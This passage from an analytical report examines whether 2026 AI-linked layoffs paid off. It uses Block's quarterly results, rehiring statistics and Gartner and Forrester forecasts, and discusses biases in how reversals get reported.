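The first-quarter figures come from Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, and most of the second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026). The third-quarter net income comes from SmartArena's *Block* (2026), which also reports that the shares rose 15.3% the day after the third-quarter results.

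Block had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by September and projects savings of $800 million to $900 million a year. The savings would cover those charges in about seven months, not counting what Block spends on AI. They come to roughly $210,000 per job cut, about twice the cost per job in the invented firm.

The third-quarter results allow a rough check on how much the cuts contributed. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million from a year earlier, to $923 million. Gross profit rose by about $580 million, while losses on loans and payments rose by about $240 million (65.6%), to $601.7 million (Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Together, these two changes would have raised income by about $340 million, so the remaining $100 million or so must have come from lower costs elsewhere.

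Most of that was in product development, where spending fell by about $80 million, or 11%, to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results, presents this as evidence that AI is making up for the job cuts.

So lower costs explain a little under a quarter of the rise in adjusted income. The job cuts may have contributed more, because Block's costs would probably have grown without them. If the company is saving $200 million or more per quarter, the cuts account for about half of the rise. The rest came from a growing business, especially lending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise "almost entirely" to Cash App's loans, but that seems too strong because other costs fell.

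Even the lower estimate is a large saving, and the cuts haven't visibly hurt Block's revenue. The company expects gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, up from the $11.98 billion it forecast in November 2025, before the cuts (The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*; the news site is unconnected to the company). This is the clearest case here of a company that cut a large share of its staff, lowered its costs and kept growing.

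#### Signs of strain

Block's figures on the quality of its software are encouraging but hard to interpret. By mid-April, each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes as in January. If the number of engineers fell by 40%, total changes still rose by about half. The share of changes that caused an incident was down more than 70% in the first quarter from a year earlier, but most of that quarter came before the layoffs, so the smaller team can't explain much of the drop. Block said that incident rates continued to improve in the two months afterwards. In August, Dorsey said that the company was also releasing products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

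Block's loan losses are the most worrying figure. They grew faster than its consumer lending, which rose 40% in the third quarter. Lending to new kinds of customers could easily cause this, and Ahuja said borrowers were repaying well. Nothing published links the losses to the job cuts. But if a smaller staff were failing to spot bad loans, losses would rise, possibly a year or more after the layoffs.

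Block also cut more jobs in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content in November 2026, without disclosing how many. An internal message that Business Insider saw mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically. In February, Dorsey had defended making one large cut by saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The tools may have since improved enough to replace more people, or Block may have misjudged how many people it needed when it planned the first cut.

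Block now has a commercial reason to present its reorganization as a success, because it has started selling its internal AI tools to other companies. Its financial results are better evidence than its statements about speed, but they are unaudited quarterly figures and don't separate the effect of AI from the effect of earlier overstaffing.

### Why reversals get more attention

Commonwealth Bank's plan shows that a company can get its staffing wrong by misjudging demand, whatever its AI can do. Klarna's experience suggests that AI can handle most customer questions while a company still needs people for the rest. Cases like these can show how a job cut succeeds or fails, but a handful of them can't show how often each outcome happens, because they weren't chosen at random and are well known because something unusual happened.

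A reversal of job cuts makes a good news story because the employer has to admit a mistake, a union may announce a victory, and the workers can describe what went wrong. When a company leaves 50 vacancies unfilled and nothing bad happens, it often makes no announcement.

Suppose that 100 companies replace staff with AI, and 80 of them save money while 20 have to reverse the cuts. If reporters write about half of the reversals and one in 20 of the successes, they will produce ten articles about reversals and four about successes. About 71% of the articles would then describe reversals, although only 20% of the companies had to reverse the cuts.

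Other biases can make job cuts look more successful than they are. Companies publicize their savings in shareholder letters, and a cut that makes service slower may never lead to a reversal or a news story. Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union that could challenge the bank's figures, but many employers would face no such challenge. Further cuts also don't show whether earlier ones succeeded. Salesforce, for example, announced 133 more job cuts in August 2026 (International Business Times UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026)).

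In June 2026, Ford said that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. This is good evidence that the tools needed expert help, though Ford also credited AI with part of its improvement in quality. Some of the 350 already worked there, so the number doesn't show that Ford laid off 350 engineers and hired them back, as simplified versions of the story suggest.

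### Data on rehiring

Employment records would give better evidence of how often companies reverse their cuts. The workforce software firm Visier found that 5.3% of terminated employees were returning to their former employers, an increase after the rate had been fairly stable since 2018. Andrea Derler, Visier's head of research, saw the increase as a sign of AI-driven firing and hiring, according to HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*.

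The 5.3% covers all terminated employees, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. It could include hotel staff let go in October and rehired in May, or factory workers rehired after the factory wins a new contract. To connect the rise to AI, Visier would need to show that rehiring rose more in jobs that AI had replaced than in similar jobs that it hadn't.

The 5.3% rehiring rate also doesn't measure how many jobs came back. If a company lays off ten support agents and later hires ten different people for the same jobs, it has fully reversed the cut, but its rehiring rate is zero. If it instead rehires one of the ten to supervise the AI, its rate is 10%, although nine of the jobs never return. So 5.3% could be higher or lower than the share of AI-linked cuts that companies reverse.

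Surveys of workers cover AI directly, but their questions are imprecise. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (November 2026) reported that 52% of US and British workers had encountered "AI rebounding", meaning the return of employees displaced by AI. If one person returns to an office of 200, all 200 could report encountering it.

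Edison gives a figure closer to a rehiring rate in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring*, reporting that 19% of US workers replaced by AI were asked to return and that most wanted higher pay and job guarantees. Not everyone who was asked necessarily returned, and workers may not know whether AI was the real reason for their dismissal. Even at face value, the figure means that about four in five were not asked back.

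Robert Half, a recruitment firm, heard from managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare who had hired people for the same or similar work after AI-linked cuts. They needed staff for human oversight, quality control and client relationships. These accounts are useful evidence of which tasks companies misjudged, but they don't measure how many companies did so, and a recruitment firm tends to hear from companies that are hiring. Bussewitz considers it hard to know how common reversals are.

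### Gartner's rehiring forecasts

Gartner has made two forecasts about rehiring that are easy to confuse. One is about companies and the other is about employees.

In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different job titles. The headline limited this prediction to customer service. A company that cut 500 agents and later hired five people for similar work would seem to count, so the prediction could come true even if very few of the jobs returned. The different job titles would also make the prediction hard for outsiders to check.

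The other is the forecast from the first section, that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI. Its wording changed during 2026. In June, Gartner wrote that it expected "up to 30%" to return, which would be true even if only 5% did. In September, Gartner (2026) wrote that 30% "will need to be rehired", which could include people whose employers never take them back. By October, Gartner was predicting that 30% will be rehired, but its headline said this would happen if companies failed to overhaul their workforce planning.

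The two forecasts are compatible. If all the companies had made cuts of the same size and half of them rehired 60% of the people they had replaced, 30% of the employees would return. But Gartner hasn't published a model behind either number. In October, it reported from a survey of HR chiefs that only 19% of organizations plan their workforce effectively. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't explain the 30% figure. Gartner promoted its own workforce planning framework in the same announcement.

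In February, the Gartner analyst Emily Potosky justified the first forecast by saying that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to fully replace human agents. AI has improved a lot since then and will improve further before 2029, so this reason is getting weaker. Another Gartner analyst, Kathy Ross, said that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, many companies would hire again when business picked up, and the forecast could come true even if AI had not failed.

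Rehiring doesn't necessarily eliminate the savings. The research firm Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, but would fill the jobs offshore or at lower wages. Like Gartner's numbers, this is a forecast. In the invented example from the first section, rehiring 300 people at $120,000 each reduced the second-year ROI from 67% to about 7%. If the firm filled those jobs for $60,000 each, its ROI would be about 37%.
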